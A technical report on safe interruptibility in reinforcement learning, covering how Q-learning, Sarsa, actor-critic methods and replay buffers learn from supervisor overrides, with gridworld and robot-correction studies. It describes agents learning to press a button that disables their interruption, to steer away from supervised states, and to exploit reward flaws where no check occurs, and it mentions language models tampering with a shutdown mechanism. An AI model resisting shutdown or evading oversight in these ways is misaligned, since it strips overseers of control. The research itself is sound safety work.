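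Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in its world. If the agent's own policy is π, the probability that it carries out action a in state s becomes

θ I(s) π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a|s).

Here π_INT is the policy that the interruption imposes, such as standing still, and I(s) describes where interruptions start. The factor θ is the chance that an interruption takes effect after someone presses the button. It is part of the agent's design and does not depend on how often people press the button.

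An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy approaches the best policy for a world without further interruptions, however often people interrupted it while it was learning. Such an agent has learned neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. The definition compares the values of the two policies from the situations the interrupted agent reaches. The strong form requires the difference to shrink to zero, while the weak form requires this only of the average difference.

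The definition also requires θ to rise to 1, so that interruptions eventually always work. But θ can't start at 1, because an agent that humans always stop at the same spot would never learn what its own action there leads to. For example, the schedule θ = 1 − c/log t after t steps, with c between 0 and 1, meets both requirements. With c = 1, an interruption would take effect about 93 percent of the time after a million steps.

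### Why Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't

The Q-learning target does not depend on the action the agent took next. An interruption therefore changes which transitions the agent experiences but not the target for any of them. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible in a finite world where every state can be reached from every other. The result also requires that the agent keep trying every action in every state, while its own policy gradually stops exploring.

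Sarsa's target does contain the next action, and they show that this makes it fail in a two-state example with a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, one action earns 1 and leads to the second state, while the other earns 0.9 and keeps the agent in the first. In the second state, the agent could earn 1 again, but an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0.

Without interruptions, always going for the reward of 1 is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and staying put is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, going for the reward of 1 is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa includes the interruptions in the values it learns, so it comes to prefer staying put, where it is never interrupted. Q-learning still values going for the reward of 1 at 2.

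A small change repairs Sarsa. In the variant that Orseau and Armstrong call Safe Sarsa, the learner draws a′ from its own policy when it computes the target, even if an interruption made it do something else. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe the same repair as a correction to the update. If the agent would have taken a₁ in the next state but had to take a₂, the correction is

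αγ [Q(s′,a₁) − Q(s′,a₂)],

where α is the learning rate. For Q-learning the correction is zero. In the left-or-right example from the start of the report, a supervisor who made the agent go right instead of left would lower the Sarsa target from 10 to 2.8. The correction puts back the missing 0.9 × (10 − 2) = 7.2.

### The policy as chosen and the policy as executed

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend this analysis to a much wider class of overrides. The usual model of a reinforcement learning problem, a Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, a discount factor, rewards R(s,a), and the probabilities P_S(s′|s,a) of reaching each next state. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one more item,

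P_A(a|π,s),

which is the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call π the virtual policy. The empirical policy, written π̇, is what the environment actually receives, so π̇(a|s) = P_A(a|π,s). Without overrides the two are the same.

P_A can depend on the whole policy, not only on what the agent does in s. For instance, a supervisor could test the policy in a simulation and let the agent act only if the policy passes. The model also covers faulty motors, random exploration and errors from compressing a network.

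In an ordinary decision process, several definitions of a good policy agree with one another. Overrides separate them. Langlois and Everitt compare three that value learners use:

| Objective | Equation for the values | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[max Q(s′,a′)] | Q-learning |
| Virtual policy value | Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[Q(s′,a′)], with a′ drawn from π | Virtual Sarsa |
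| Empirical policy value | Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ E[Q(s′,a′)], with a′ drawn from π̇ | Empirical Sarsa |

E is the average over possible next states and, in the two Sarsa equations, over next actions. In all three cases, the policy then takes the action with the highest Q.

P_A does not appear in the Bellman optimality equation. The equation therefore has the same solution as in a world without overrides, and the agent learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened. The virtual policy value also leaves out P_A. The learner estimates how well it would do if it could carry out its own policy, and that policy stops changing only when it is the best one for a world without overrides.

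The empirical policy value accounts for later overrides but not for an override of the current action. Q(s,a) is the true expected return if a is executed now and the supervisor continues to intervene afterwards. The learner therefore avoids states where overrides will reduce its reward, but values its current action as if it will be executed. Langlois and Everitt say it has an "adversarial state incentive", a reason to bring about states where the supervisor is less likely to intervene. It lacks an "adversarial policy incentive", a reason to choose its current action, or disguise its policy, so that the supervisor has no cause to intervene.

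Suppose a robot at a fork can take a long route that earns 6, or a short route that earns nothing but leads to a gate. At the gate, "go" earns 10 and "stop" earns 0, and either action ends the episode. A supervisor replaces "go" with "stop" half the time, and γ is 0.9. Under Bellman optimality or the virtual policy value, the short route is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot takes it. Under the empirical policy value, the short route is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the robot takes the long route, though it would still choose "go" if it reached the gate.

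Langlois and Everitt tested whether value learners take account of overridden actions, using a task with one state and one step. The three actions had rewards of 1, 0 and −1, and the override rule favoured whichever actions the policy was least likely to choose. All three value learners settled on the action with reward 1. The rule let that action through only about 2 percent of the time, so they earned −0.46 on average. Empirical Sarsa did no better than the other two because there was no later state for it to avoid.

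Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the optimal values of the world without overrides if every action is executed infinitely often in every state. For Virtual Sarsa, exploration must also fade out. Ordinary ε-greedy exploration doesn't guarantee that every action is executed infinitely often in every state, because a supervisor may override the random actions too.

Empirical Sarsa converges if its equations have a solution, but they may not have one. In the counterexample, the agent can end the episode with a reward of 2 or −2, or take a reward of 1 and face the same decision again, with γ at 0.9. The supervisor steps in only if the policy always takes the 1, and then forces the choice that earns −2. As long as the agent plans to take the 2, taking the 1 first looks better, at 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. Once it always takes the 1, the supervisor steps in and the value of taking the 1 drops to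 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so the agent should switch back.

### On-policy or off-policy doesn't settle the matter

Orseau and Armstrong attribute Sarsa's failure to on-policy learning, as does *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), whose experiments appear below. Langlois and Everitt reject that explanation. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, because it learns the value of its current policy, yet it ends up with the same values as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa is also on-policy but ends up with different values. Langlois and Everitt's direct reward maximiser, an evolution strategy that compares whole policies by the total reward they collect, is on-policy too, and it took full account of the overrides.

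Safe Sarsa had in effect already provided the counterexample in 2016, because it uses the same update rule as Virtual Sarsa. Whether a value learner takes account of overridden actions depends on its objective, and specifically on where the later actions in its target come from. This distinction is also more useful for replay than the label "off-policy", which in its ordinary sense applies to every agent that learns from old data and so can't be used to distinguish one replay learner from another.

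### Carrying the result over to a replay buffer

Langlois and Everitt's algorithms use each transition once, as it arrives. Applying their results to a replay buffer is therefore an inference from the update rules, though a separate convergence proof supports it for Q-learning.

Take all the stored transitions in which action a was executed in state s. They may come from thousands of policy versions, and in some of them a supervisor, not the agent, may have picked a. The environment responded to all of them according to the same probabilities, P_S(s′|s,a). The average one-step target is therefore

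R(s,a) + γ Σ P_S(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′),

whichever versions supplied the data. Past policies and past overrides affect how many transitions of each kind the buffer holds. In a table, that influences how fast an estimate improves but not where it settles. The age of the data makes no difference to the final values either. A supervisor who intervened constantly in the first half of training and never in the second would leave them unchanged, provided that the buffer still covers every action in every state.

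The argument holds only if the buffer records the executed action, which is up to the designer. It also applies only to overrides. If a supervisor ends the episode without changing the action, the stored outcome changes, and Q-learning learns from that outcome like any other.

*Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay* (Szlak and Shamir, 2021) proves that tabular Q-learning with replay converges to the optimal values. The agent makes M replay updates after every K steps, drawing uniformly from everything it has stored. The model doesn't include overrides, but the proof doesn't require a fixed exploration strategy, only that the agent visits every state-action pair within a bounded time from any starting state. The result should therefore also cover a changing policy with a supervisor's overrides, if the two together still meet that condition.

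Replay reuses stored outcomes instead of drawing new ones from the environment, which makes the proof difficult. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and three of its four stored outcomes happen to be 1s. Replaying them pulls the estimate towards 0.75, no matter how many times the learner repeats them. Only new experience brings the stored average closer to 0.5. Szlak and Shamir's bound on the time to convergence therefore gets worse as replay becomes more intensive, but even heavy replay doesn't prevent convergence as long as the agent keeps acting often enough.

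The result has two limits. The proof assumes a buffer that never discards anything, whereas a real one drops its oldest data. Szlak and Shamir suggest that one might handle a bounded buffer by ensuring it represents all states and actions well enough. The bound is also far too loose to predict how long learning takes. For ordinary Q-learning updates, it contains the product of the number of states and the number of actions, raised to a power proportional to 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 at γ = 0.99.

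### When an override hides an action completely

A supervisor who always blocks an action breaks the coverage condition. The buffer then holds no record of what the action would have done, so a tabular learner keeps the initial value the designer gave that action. If that value is high, the agent keeps choosing the action and the supervisor keeps blocking it. Q-learning doesn't truly ignore the overrides in this case, because it has no data about what would happen without them and relies on the designer's initial guess.

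A neural network's estimate of a blocked action's value may be worse, since updates for other states also change it. Normally an agent corrects an overestimated value by trying the action. A supervisor who blocks the action prevents this correction, which Fujimoto and colleagues' passive agents also lacked. The max in the Q-learning target then passes the error back to earlier states. By this reasoning, a deep Q-learner could be drawn towards states where a supervisor always stops it.

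A bounded buffer makes this more likely. Suppose the supervisor lets "go" through once in 1,000 visits to the gate, and visits to the gate make up 1 percent of all steps. A buffer of a million transitions would then hold about ten records of "go", while a buffer of 10,000 would usually hold none. A tabular learner would keep what it had learned from the discarded records, but a network might not.

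### Update rules that let past overrides in

When Sarsa is trained by replay, it computes its target using the stored next action, a′. If a supervisor chose that action, the target is based on the override, even if it happened 100,000 updates ago and the supervisor has since stopped intervening. The learner's estimate then reflects the average of what the agent and its supervisors did in the next state over the whole period the buffer covers.

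Suppose that in the invented example the supervisor retires, but half the stored visits to the gate still end in a forced "stop". The short route is now really worth 9. Leaving exploration aside, four learners that train on this buffer would value it as follows:

| Target | Estimated value of the short route | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|
| One-step Q-learning | 9 | Short |
| Sarsa with a′ drawn from the current policy | 9 | Short |
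| Sarsa with the stored a′ | 4.5 | Long |
| Two-step Q-learning | 4.5 | Long |

Sarsa with the stored a′ and two-step Q-learning both keep avoiding the gate after it is no longer guarded. A tabular learner keeps the low value until it explores the short route again, even if the records of the overrides have already left the buffer.

Many actor-critic methods, which train one network to act and another to estimate values, resemble Virtual Sarsa. DDPG, TD3 and SAC all compute their one-step targets with a next action a′ from the current policy or a recent copy of it, so past overrides can't affect the targets through a′. We can infer only by analogy that these methods would ignore overrides, because the theorem for Virtual Sarsa covers tables and a policy that stops exploring, whereas SAC uses networks and deliberately keeps its policy random.

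Overrides can, however, affect the values that some actor-critic methods learn. The version of SAC that Kleuker and colleagues trained with λ-returns adds up many stored rewards, which overrides influenced. A2C, another actor-critic, estimates a value for each state, not for each action. Its estimate for a state averages over what happened there, including the supervisor's actions.

An n-step return includes the n − 1 executed actions that followed the first, so it includes overrides just as it includes old behaviour. Whether a particular override counts can depend on its position. In a straight corridor that leads to the gate, consider a learner that uses 3-step returns. From one or two steps before the gate, the return runs through the gate and includes the forced "stop". From exactly three steps before, the return ends at the gate, where the learner uses the value of its own best action,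 "go", and so leaves out the override. The pattern repeats further back, so the learner misses the override only at distances that are multiples of three. In a less regular world, these cases would mix, and the learner would be partly sensitive to overrides.

Fedus and colleagues found that DQN and Rainbow benefited from a larger buffer only with n-step returns, but these returns also make a learner sensitive to overrides from the whole period the buffer covers. A designer who wants an agent to ignore overrides therefore has reason to choose n = 1, but may then gain less from a large buffer.

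### The off switch and the whisky

Leike and colleagues tested two deep learning agents in small grid worlds. In the off-switch task, an agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. The way to the goal leads through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds the agent in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. The agent can disable the interruption by taking a detour over a button. An interrupted episode has a return of about −100, so an agent that only maximises reward should press the button. Leike and colleagues wanted an agent that neither seeks nor avoids interruption, and their safety score counts only the episodes without one.

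A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow did not, which is what Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts. The interruption replaced the agent's move with "up", which ran it into a wall. Rainbow trained on "up" as the action in those transitions, so it learned that going up in that cell is useless. In the half of the episodes without an interruption, its own move went through, and it learned that the cell lies on a good route to the goal. Leike and colleagues had to change their code slightly so that Rainbow would learn from the executed action.

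The same property is a weakness in the whisky-and-gold task. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching the gold at the goal and 5 for drinking a flask of whisky on the way. After drinking the whisky, it acts at random 90 percent of the time and takes far longer to reach the gold. Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning values the state after drinking as if the agent could still walk straight to the goal. Rainbow learned to walk around the flask when its Q-learning update was replaced with a Sarsa update.

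These results depend on Leike and colleagues replacing Rainbow's usual 3-step returns with 1-step returns. They made the change because, with 3-step returns, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. In a 3-step return that starts with the drink, the next two actions come from the record, and most of those were random. Rainbow in its usual form is therefore not indifferent to changes in its actions. Leike and colleagues describe its behaviour with n-step returns as partly on-policy.

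The Sarsa version of Rainbow comes closest of these experiments to testing replayed Sarsa, but it doesn't show what very old overrides do. The buffer held only the latest 10,000 transitions of a run of a million steps. With one update every two steps, the oldest transition was 5,000 updates old, compared with 250,000 for standard DQN. The whisky also had the same effect throughout training, so old and new data reflected the same effect. And because the whisky raised the agent's own exploration rate, a next action drawn afresh from its policy would have been just as random as a stored one. The result therefore can't distinguish virtual Sarsa from empirical Sarsa.

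Langlois and Everitt's experiments do separate them, though without a replay buffer. They used tables, a smaller whisky world, and a version of the whisky that overrides the agent's actions and leaves its policy alone. They also built a task of their own, in which the agent chooses between doing a job for real and doing it in a simulation. In 10 percent of cases it ends up in the other one. It can then complete the job properly or exploit a flaw in the reward:

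| | Complete | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 |
| Real job | 2 | 3 |

Before the agent acts on the real job, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the answer is "exploit", the supervisor aborts the job, which costs the agent 3. The three value learners behaved as the theory predicts in all three tasks:

| Algorithm | Real job or simulation? | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
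|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Real job | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Real job | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Yes | No |

In the supervised job, all 100 training runs of each algorithm produced the same policy. The off-switch results were a little less consistent, because individual runs of Virtual Sarsa switched between strategies. Langlois and Everitt think the fixed learning rate they used in that task made training unstable.

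All three learners tried to exploit the flaw in both places. From the published rewards, Q-learning's final estimate for choosing the real job should be 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. With the supervisor aborting every real job, that choice earns 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. More training does not correct this error, because Q-learning estimates what the choice would earn without the supervisor. Empirical Sarsa's estimate accounts for the aborted job, so it chooses the simulation, which earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6. An agent that always completed the job honestly would earn 1.8.

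Even so, Langlois and Everitt call Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably the most desirable agents here. Both agents repeatedly walk into the supervisor's check, which makes the flaw in the reward obvious, whereas Empirical Sarsa exploits the same flaw where nobody is checking.

Whether an agent should ignore overrides depends on what they are for. An agent that ignores them leaves its off switch alone but also drinks the whisky, while one that takes account of them avoids the whisky but disables the switch. Langlois and Everitt note that an agent could get both right if its designer chose, for each kind of intervention, whether to present it as a changed action or as part of how the world works. Orseau and Armstrong consider an interruption scheduled for 2 a.m. every night. The agent shouldn't resist it but should finish or secure its work beforehand, and an agent that expects no interruptions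 has no reason to do that. They suggest that this may need a completely different solution.

### Overrides in larger agents

Recent studies of larger agents examine how trained systems respond to intervention, not what interventions teach a value learner during training. *ShutdownMod* (2026) tests how language models respond to shutdown requests mid-task, and cites an earlier experiment in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to finish their work.

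*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) applies the modified-action model to simulated drones. The navigation policy needs a memory because its information about nearby aircraft is often late or missing. During an override, the supervisor steers while the policy's memory keeps updating on a flight path that the policy didn't choose. After the policy regained control, collisions were more likely, and its memory held less usable information about the task. Giving the network information about the interruption helped, and the best of three designs reduced collisions after interruptions by 74 percent without making uninterrupted flights worse. So even if an agent's values take no account of overrides, an override can still change how it behaves afterwards.

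## Which action should the buffer record when an override occurs?

One-step Q-learning ignores overrides only if its buffer records the action that reached the environment. If the buffer records the action the agent proposed, the learner treats the supervisor as part of the environment and adapts to the overrides. In a simulated drone task, agents did best when the buffer kept the proposed action and subtracted a penalty from the reward. But a penalty can also give an agent an incentive to escape supervision. Robots that learn from human corrections usually store the human's action, and some systems from 2026 also keep the robot's actions that led to the correction.

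### What a learner concludes from each record

Leike and colleagues changed their code for the off-switch task so that Rainbow learned from "up", the move that was executed, instead of "left", the move it proposed. Without this change, Rainbow would have attributed getting stuck to "left", which would have given it an incentive to press the button that disables the interruption.

We can quantify the difference with the invented gate example from the previous section. The long route is worth 6. The short route has a gate where "go" earns 10 and "stop" earns 0, but a supervisor changes "go" to "stop" half the time.

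| Recorded action | Estimated value of "go" | Estimated value of the short route | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed | 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | Short |
| Proposed | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | Long |

Both rows use the same one-step Q-learning update on the same experience. Only the label on the overridden steps differs.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe how overrides change the environment from the agent's side. Suppose a safety check rejects the proposed action in state s and picks a safe action ã with probability π_r(ã|s). The probability of reaching s′ is then

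Σ π_r(ã|s) T(s,ã,s′),

where T(s,ã,s′) is the usual probability of reaching s′ after ã, and the sum runs over the safe actions. The reward changes in the same way. The rejected action doesn't appear in the formula, so a learner that records proposed actions can't tell one rejected action from another.

A tabular Q-learner with these records should find the best policy for the altered environment, as long as the check stays the same. Its values account for overrides of the current action, unlike those of Langlois and Everitt's Empirical Sarsa. But old overrides can now bias one-step targets too. If the supervisor at the gate retires, half the old records of "go" still show a reward of 0, and the learner undervalues "go" as long as it replays them.

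Executed actions avoid this bias, but they leave the learner with no evidence about an action that the supervisor always blocks.

### Four ways to record an override

Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options. In the table, the supervisor at the gate always replaces "go" with "stop", and the penalty is 1:

| Option | Stored action and reward | What the learner can conclude |
|---|---|---|
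| Proposed action | "go", 0 | "Go" is worth 0 |
| Proposed action with a penalty | "go", −1 | "Go" is worth −1 |
| Executed action | "stop", 0 | "Stop" is worth 0 |
| Both | "go", −1 and "stop", 0 | "Go" is worth −1 and "stop" is worth 0 |

In every case, the stored next state is the one that followed the executed action.

If the buffer records only proposed actions, "go" ends up with the same value as "stop". Training then doesn't discourage the agent from proposing "go", and the supervisor has to keep overriding it. Adding a penalty for overrides gives "go" a lower value than "stop".

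Designers disagree on which option to use. Of the 17 general-purpose methods for overriding unsafe actions that Krasowski and colleagues list, six train on the proposed action with a penalty, five on the proposed action alone, and only two on the executed action. The other four use a special algorithm, apply the check only after training, or have no listed option.

### A test on a simulated drone

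To compare the options, Krasowski and colleagues trained agents to hold a simulated quadrotor steady in two dimensions while random disturbances pushed it. Before each step, a safety check tested whether the proposed action was certain to keep the drone within a set of safe states. If it wasn't, the system either replaced the action with a random safe one or projected it onto the nearest safe action.

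They used five algorithms, with ten runs of 200,000 steps each. Three of the algorithms, TD3, SAC and DQN, learn from a replay buffer. The other two were versions of PPO, an on-policy method that trains on fresh data, with continuous and with discrete actions. Averaged over all five, the results were:

| Record | Random replacement | Projection to the nearest safe action |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action with a penalty | Highest reward, fewest overrides | Highest reward, fewest overrides |
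| Proposed action | Did well | Did much worse than with replacement |
| Executed action, or both | Hurt performance | Helped performance |

The agents with a penalty even earned more than the average agent trained without any safety check. A simple constant penalty was enough.

Krasowski and colleagues suggest that recording the executed action harms learning when the override substitutes a random safe action, because that action can be far from anything the agent would have done. The harm is clear in the separate results for PPO, which assumes that its training data comes from the current policy. They therefore recommend using the penalty where possible, and recording the executed action alone only for off-policy methods.

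Two of the five algorithms have no replay buffer, so the averages are weaker evidence about replay than they seem. The harm from recording executed actions was most prominent in the algorithm whose assumptions those actions violate, and Q-learning doesn't make those assumptions. The runs were also too short to test what happens when a buffer drops its old overrides. SAC's buffer could hold 500,000 transitions and DQN's could hold a million, so both kept the whole run, while TD3's kept only the latest 100,000.

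The difference between replacement and projection may not carry over to other tasks either. Krasowski and colleagues also trained the agents to balance a pendulum. Discrete PPO did badly on this task when it trained on executed actions under projection, although recording executed actions under projection had helped on average with the drone. After training, the check still overrode 28 percent of its actions, compared with almost none when it had trained with the penalty. One possible reason is that an agent that trains only on corrected actions gets no signal that its own proposals were out of bounds.

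A penalty works well when the agent can't influence the safety check. The drone could avoid penalties only by proposing safer actions. In the off-switch task, an agent could also avoid them by pressing the button, so a penalty would strengthen the incentive to press it, which Orseau and Armstrong wanted to remove. Krasowski and colleagues warn that the penalty might fail in other environments if the agent finds a way to exploit the reward.

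### Leaving interrupted steps out

Another option is to discard the overridden steps. A single one-step Q-learner that stores executed actions does not need to do this, because its records are already accurate. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows that discarding these steps can help when several agents learn at the same time and each knows only its own actions.

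In their example, two self-driving cars travel on a narrow road, with Adam's in front and Bob's behind. Adam often takes control to brake, except when Bob's car is so close that he fears a collision. Nobody interrupts Bob's car, but it learns to follow too closely, because Adam then doesn't brake and both cars go faster. Recording the executed action doesn't solve this, because the override changes the actions of Adam's car, and Bob's car already has an accurate record of its own.

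El Mhamdi and colleagues propose giving every agent a signal whenever any agent is interrupted, so that all of them can discard that step. They prove that the remaining steps then have the same transition probabilities as they would without interruptions. The proof assumes that, given the state and the actions, the chance of an interruption does not depend on what happens next.

If it does, discarding steps biases the data. Suppose that a robot crosses a slippery bridge safely 90 percent of the time and slides towards the edge the other 10 percent. The supervisor steps in only after a slide, and the designer discards every step that ended in one. The remaining records put the chance of a safe crossing at

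0.9 / (0.9 + 0) = 100 percent,

so the robot learns that the bridge is not slippery. This is an invented case of a general problem that El Mhamdi and colleagues describe, in which removing every transition into a state makes that state seem unreachable. A supervisor who blocks some crossings at random before they begin causes no such bias. One who waits to see how the crossing goes does, and people who watch robots often work that way.

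Discarding steps also leaves gaps in the record, and an n-step return must not span them. With neural networks, interruptions could still distort learning by pushing agents into certain states more often, and the network may then overfit to those states. El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest replaying steps more often if they come long after the last interruption, but leave this to future work.

### How robots store human corrections

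In robotics, an override is often a person taking over the controls to help. The person usually knows how to do the task, so designers want the robot to learn from the override data.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system in which a person watches the robot and can take over with a hand-held controller. When the person takes over, the system stores their actions in two buffers, instead of the ones the robot would have taken. One buffer starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and the other also holds everything the robot does on its own. Each training batch draws half its transitions from each buffer.

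This gives corrections a lot of weight. Suppose the demonstration buffer holds 5,000 transitions and the other holds 50,000. Each correction is in both buffers, so the learner draws it 11 times as often as one of the robot's own steps. The target takes its next action from the current policy, as in SAC, so later overrides don't directly affect it. Robots trained this way succeeded every time on nearly all tasks after one to 2.5 hours of practice, whereas robots that only imitated a similar amount of human data succeeded about half the time on average.

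Three methods from 2026 change what the system stores or how it uses the records:

| System | How it stores human actions | What it keeps about the robot's mistake | Training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL (2024) | In both buffers | The ordinary records of the steps before the correction | One stored reward, then the current policy's next action |
| PACT | As in HIL-SERL | A pair made up of the human's action and the robot's action in the same state | As in HIL-SERL, but lower for the steps that led to the correction |
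| Max-Q | In one buffer, without labels | The ordinary records | The observed return |
| ReF-HIL | With a label, and also in a buffer of their own | A separate list of up to ten actions before each correction | One stored reward, then the better of the current policy's action and a reference action |

### Whether rescues inflate value estimates

Luo, Xu and colleagues advise operators to avoid repeatedly making long corrections that end in success. They warn that these corrections cause the learner to overestimate values, especially early in training, and can make training unstable.

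*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains this as misplaced credit. If a robot makes a mistake and a person rescues it, the reward for success spreads back to the mistake as well as to the rescue. The robot then becomes more likely to repeat the mistake.

How easily this happens depends on the target. In a hypothetical example, a robot drops a plug and could never recover alone, but a person takes over and earns a reward of 1 ten steps later. With γ = 0.95, the observed return after the drop is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so a learner trained on returns assigns the drop a value of 0.60. This value is accurate for the robot and its helper together but far too high for the robot alone.

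HIL-SERL's one-step target uses the value of the action the robot itself would take after dropping the plug. If the network correctly valued that action at 0, the drop would get no credit. However, the buffer may contain only the person's successful actions from that point, and the network may extend their high value to the robot's own actions, which were never tried there. The drop would then be overvalued because of the same lack of evidence that hurt passive learners.

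The method of Liu and colleagues, PACT, tries to correct such errors with the action the person rejected. It takes the state where the person stepped in and compares the estimated values of the two actions:

max(Q(s, robot's action) − Q(s, human's action), 0).

A positive result means the learner assigns a higher value to the action the person overruled than to the person's correction. PACT uses a second network, trained on demonstrations to estimate task progress, to find the stretch before the correction where things went wrong. It then subtracts this positive result from the targets for those steps, in full at the end of the stretch and less towards its start. If the learner already assigns the human's action a higher value, PACT subtracts nothing, even if both values are inflated.

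On five real robot tasks, PACT raised the average success rate from HIL-SERL's 58.0 percent to 82.5 percent and reduced the share of steps under human control from 47.1 to 32.3 percent. The gain was largest on the hardest task, assembly, where success rose from 10 to 62.5 percent. These results fit the explanation but do not prove it, because PACT also trains the policy directly to copy the person's action and move away from its own.

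*Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (Wang and Wang, 2026) treats the same spread of credit as an advantage. Wang and Wang train their learner on observed returns so that successful corrections count directly. The policy then imitates either its own action or a stored one, whichever has the higher estimated value. On a real USB-insertion task, the method reached 99 percent success in 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach 100 percent. Wang and Wang had not yet compared the two kinds of target with all else held constant, so the speed may come from the imitation rule or from planning several actions at once.

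In *ReF-HIL*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that returns after a rescue can raise the value of the mistakes before it. Their system keeps a separate list of the robot's last actions before each correction and trains the learner to rank them below a reference action learned from successful human experience. The person can also mark a state as beyond recovery, and the learner then values that state as if the robot would incur the penalty for every remaining step and never succeed.

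ReF-HIL succeeded in 91.7 to 100 percent of attempts on five real tasks, compared with at most 16.7 percent for HIL-SERL. HIL-SERL may have scored low partly because its training time was limited. It usually needed an hour or more in the original HIL-SERL experiments, while ReF-HIL reached 90 percent success in 18 to 63 minutes.

Such systems can also undervalue good actions far from the goal, even while corrections inflate the value of mistakes. Luo, Wang and colleagues checked value estimates along a successful attempt at routing a cable. After five minutes of training without guidance from human experience, a learner badly underestimated the value of the early steps, because value from the reward at the end had not yet spread back that far.

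### When overrides become rare

As an agent improves, its supervisor has less to correct. In ReF-HIL's plug-insertion task, human intervention eventually fell to zero. With no new overrides coming in, a buffer that drops its oldest data first will in time lose the ones it has.

Suppose a supervisor overrides 1 percent of an agent's steps during the first 500,000 steps and only one step in 100,000 after that. The buffer holds a million transitions and the batch size is 32:

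| Environment steps so far | Overrides in the buffer | Batches with an override |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | About 5,005 | About 1 in 7 |
| 1,500,000 | About 10 | About 1 in 3,100 |

At the first point, all but about five of the overrides come from the first half of training, when the agent behaved very differently. At the second, almost none remain in the buffer. If the records carried penalties, the learner now has almost no data showing that the penalised actions were bad, so a network's estimates for those actions can drift with every update.

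Deep learning agents do forget dangers in this way. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) report that even in toy problems, agents periodically forget catastrophic states under a new policy and return to them. They trained a separate "fear" model to predict how likely a catastrophe is in the near future, and added a penalty based on its prediction to the learner's objective. DQN agents with the fear model solved problems that ordinary DQN agents could not, and did better in several Atari games. Overrides present the same difficulty as these catastrophes, because as a policy improves, it produces less of the data that taught it to be careful.

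*Trial without Error* (2017) describes a test in which a human supervisor at first blocked every catastrophic action. After that, nobody blocked the agent, but it received a negative reward for each catastrophe. It learned to avoid most of them, but the rate levelled off above zero. In the game Pong, an agent that still had a supervisor kept attempting about one catastrophic action per 100 episodes. Making its choices less random did not help, and its attempts fell only when the researchers set the learning rate to zero, which suggests that continued training made it forget what it had learned. The agent was A3C, an on-policy method without a replay buffer, so it could not replay old overrides. A large buffer should delay this forgetting until the overrides leave it.

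HIL-SERL and ReF-HIL store human data in a separate buffer so that the growing amount of ordinary experience doesn't dilute the corrections. But HIL-SERL protects only the person's actions. The robot's mistakes before each correction go into the ordinary buffer, where new experience dilutes them. ReF-HIL's separate list also preserves evidence of what not to do, but this means keeping judgements about policy versions that no longer exist. A record of what the person did and what followed stays accurate as long as the environment doesn't change. A penalty or ranking also reflects the person's opinion of the robot's ability at the time, so it can become outdated as the robot improves. An action that was reckless early in training may be safe later.

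## What does old data teach when interventions depended on the policy version?

If a supervisor often ended episodes under one version of the policy and rarely under another, a value learner that replays both sets of episodes learns an average that is right for neither. The agent may then avoid an action that has become the best one, so it is slower to collect the data that would correct the mistake. In small experiments, labeling old data by when in training it was collected helps, but the labels can't show how the supervisor will treat a version that hasn't acted yet.

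### An average over versions

After an outcome intervention, the buffer correctly records that the agent took action a, but the supervisor partly determined the result. Let m_k(s,a) be the average one-step target over the records in which version k took a in state s. By the mixture formula, version k made about N_k d_k(s) π_k(a|s) of these records. A tabular learner that replays the buffer uniformly therefore settles on

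Q(s,a) = Σ N_k d_k(s) π_k(a|s) m_k(s,a) / Σ N_k d_k(s) π_k(a|s).

The weights favour the versions that chose action a most often. This matters if the supervisor treated versions differently, but not if the environment treats all versions alike, because every m_k is then the same.

The two invented versions from earlier show the size of the error. Suppose going left in s earns 10 unless a supervisor ends the episode first, and going right always earns 8. Either move ends the episode.

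| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Whole buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of going left | 10,800 | 8,000 | 18,800 |
| Share of these the supervisor stopped | 50% | 5% | 31% |
| Average reward for left | 5 | 9.5 | 6.9 |
| Average reward for right | 8 | 8 | 8 |

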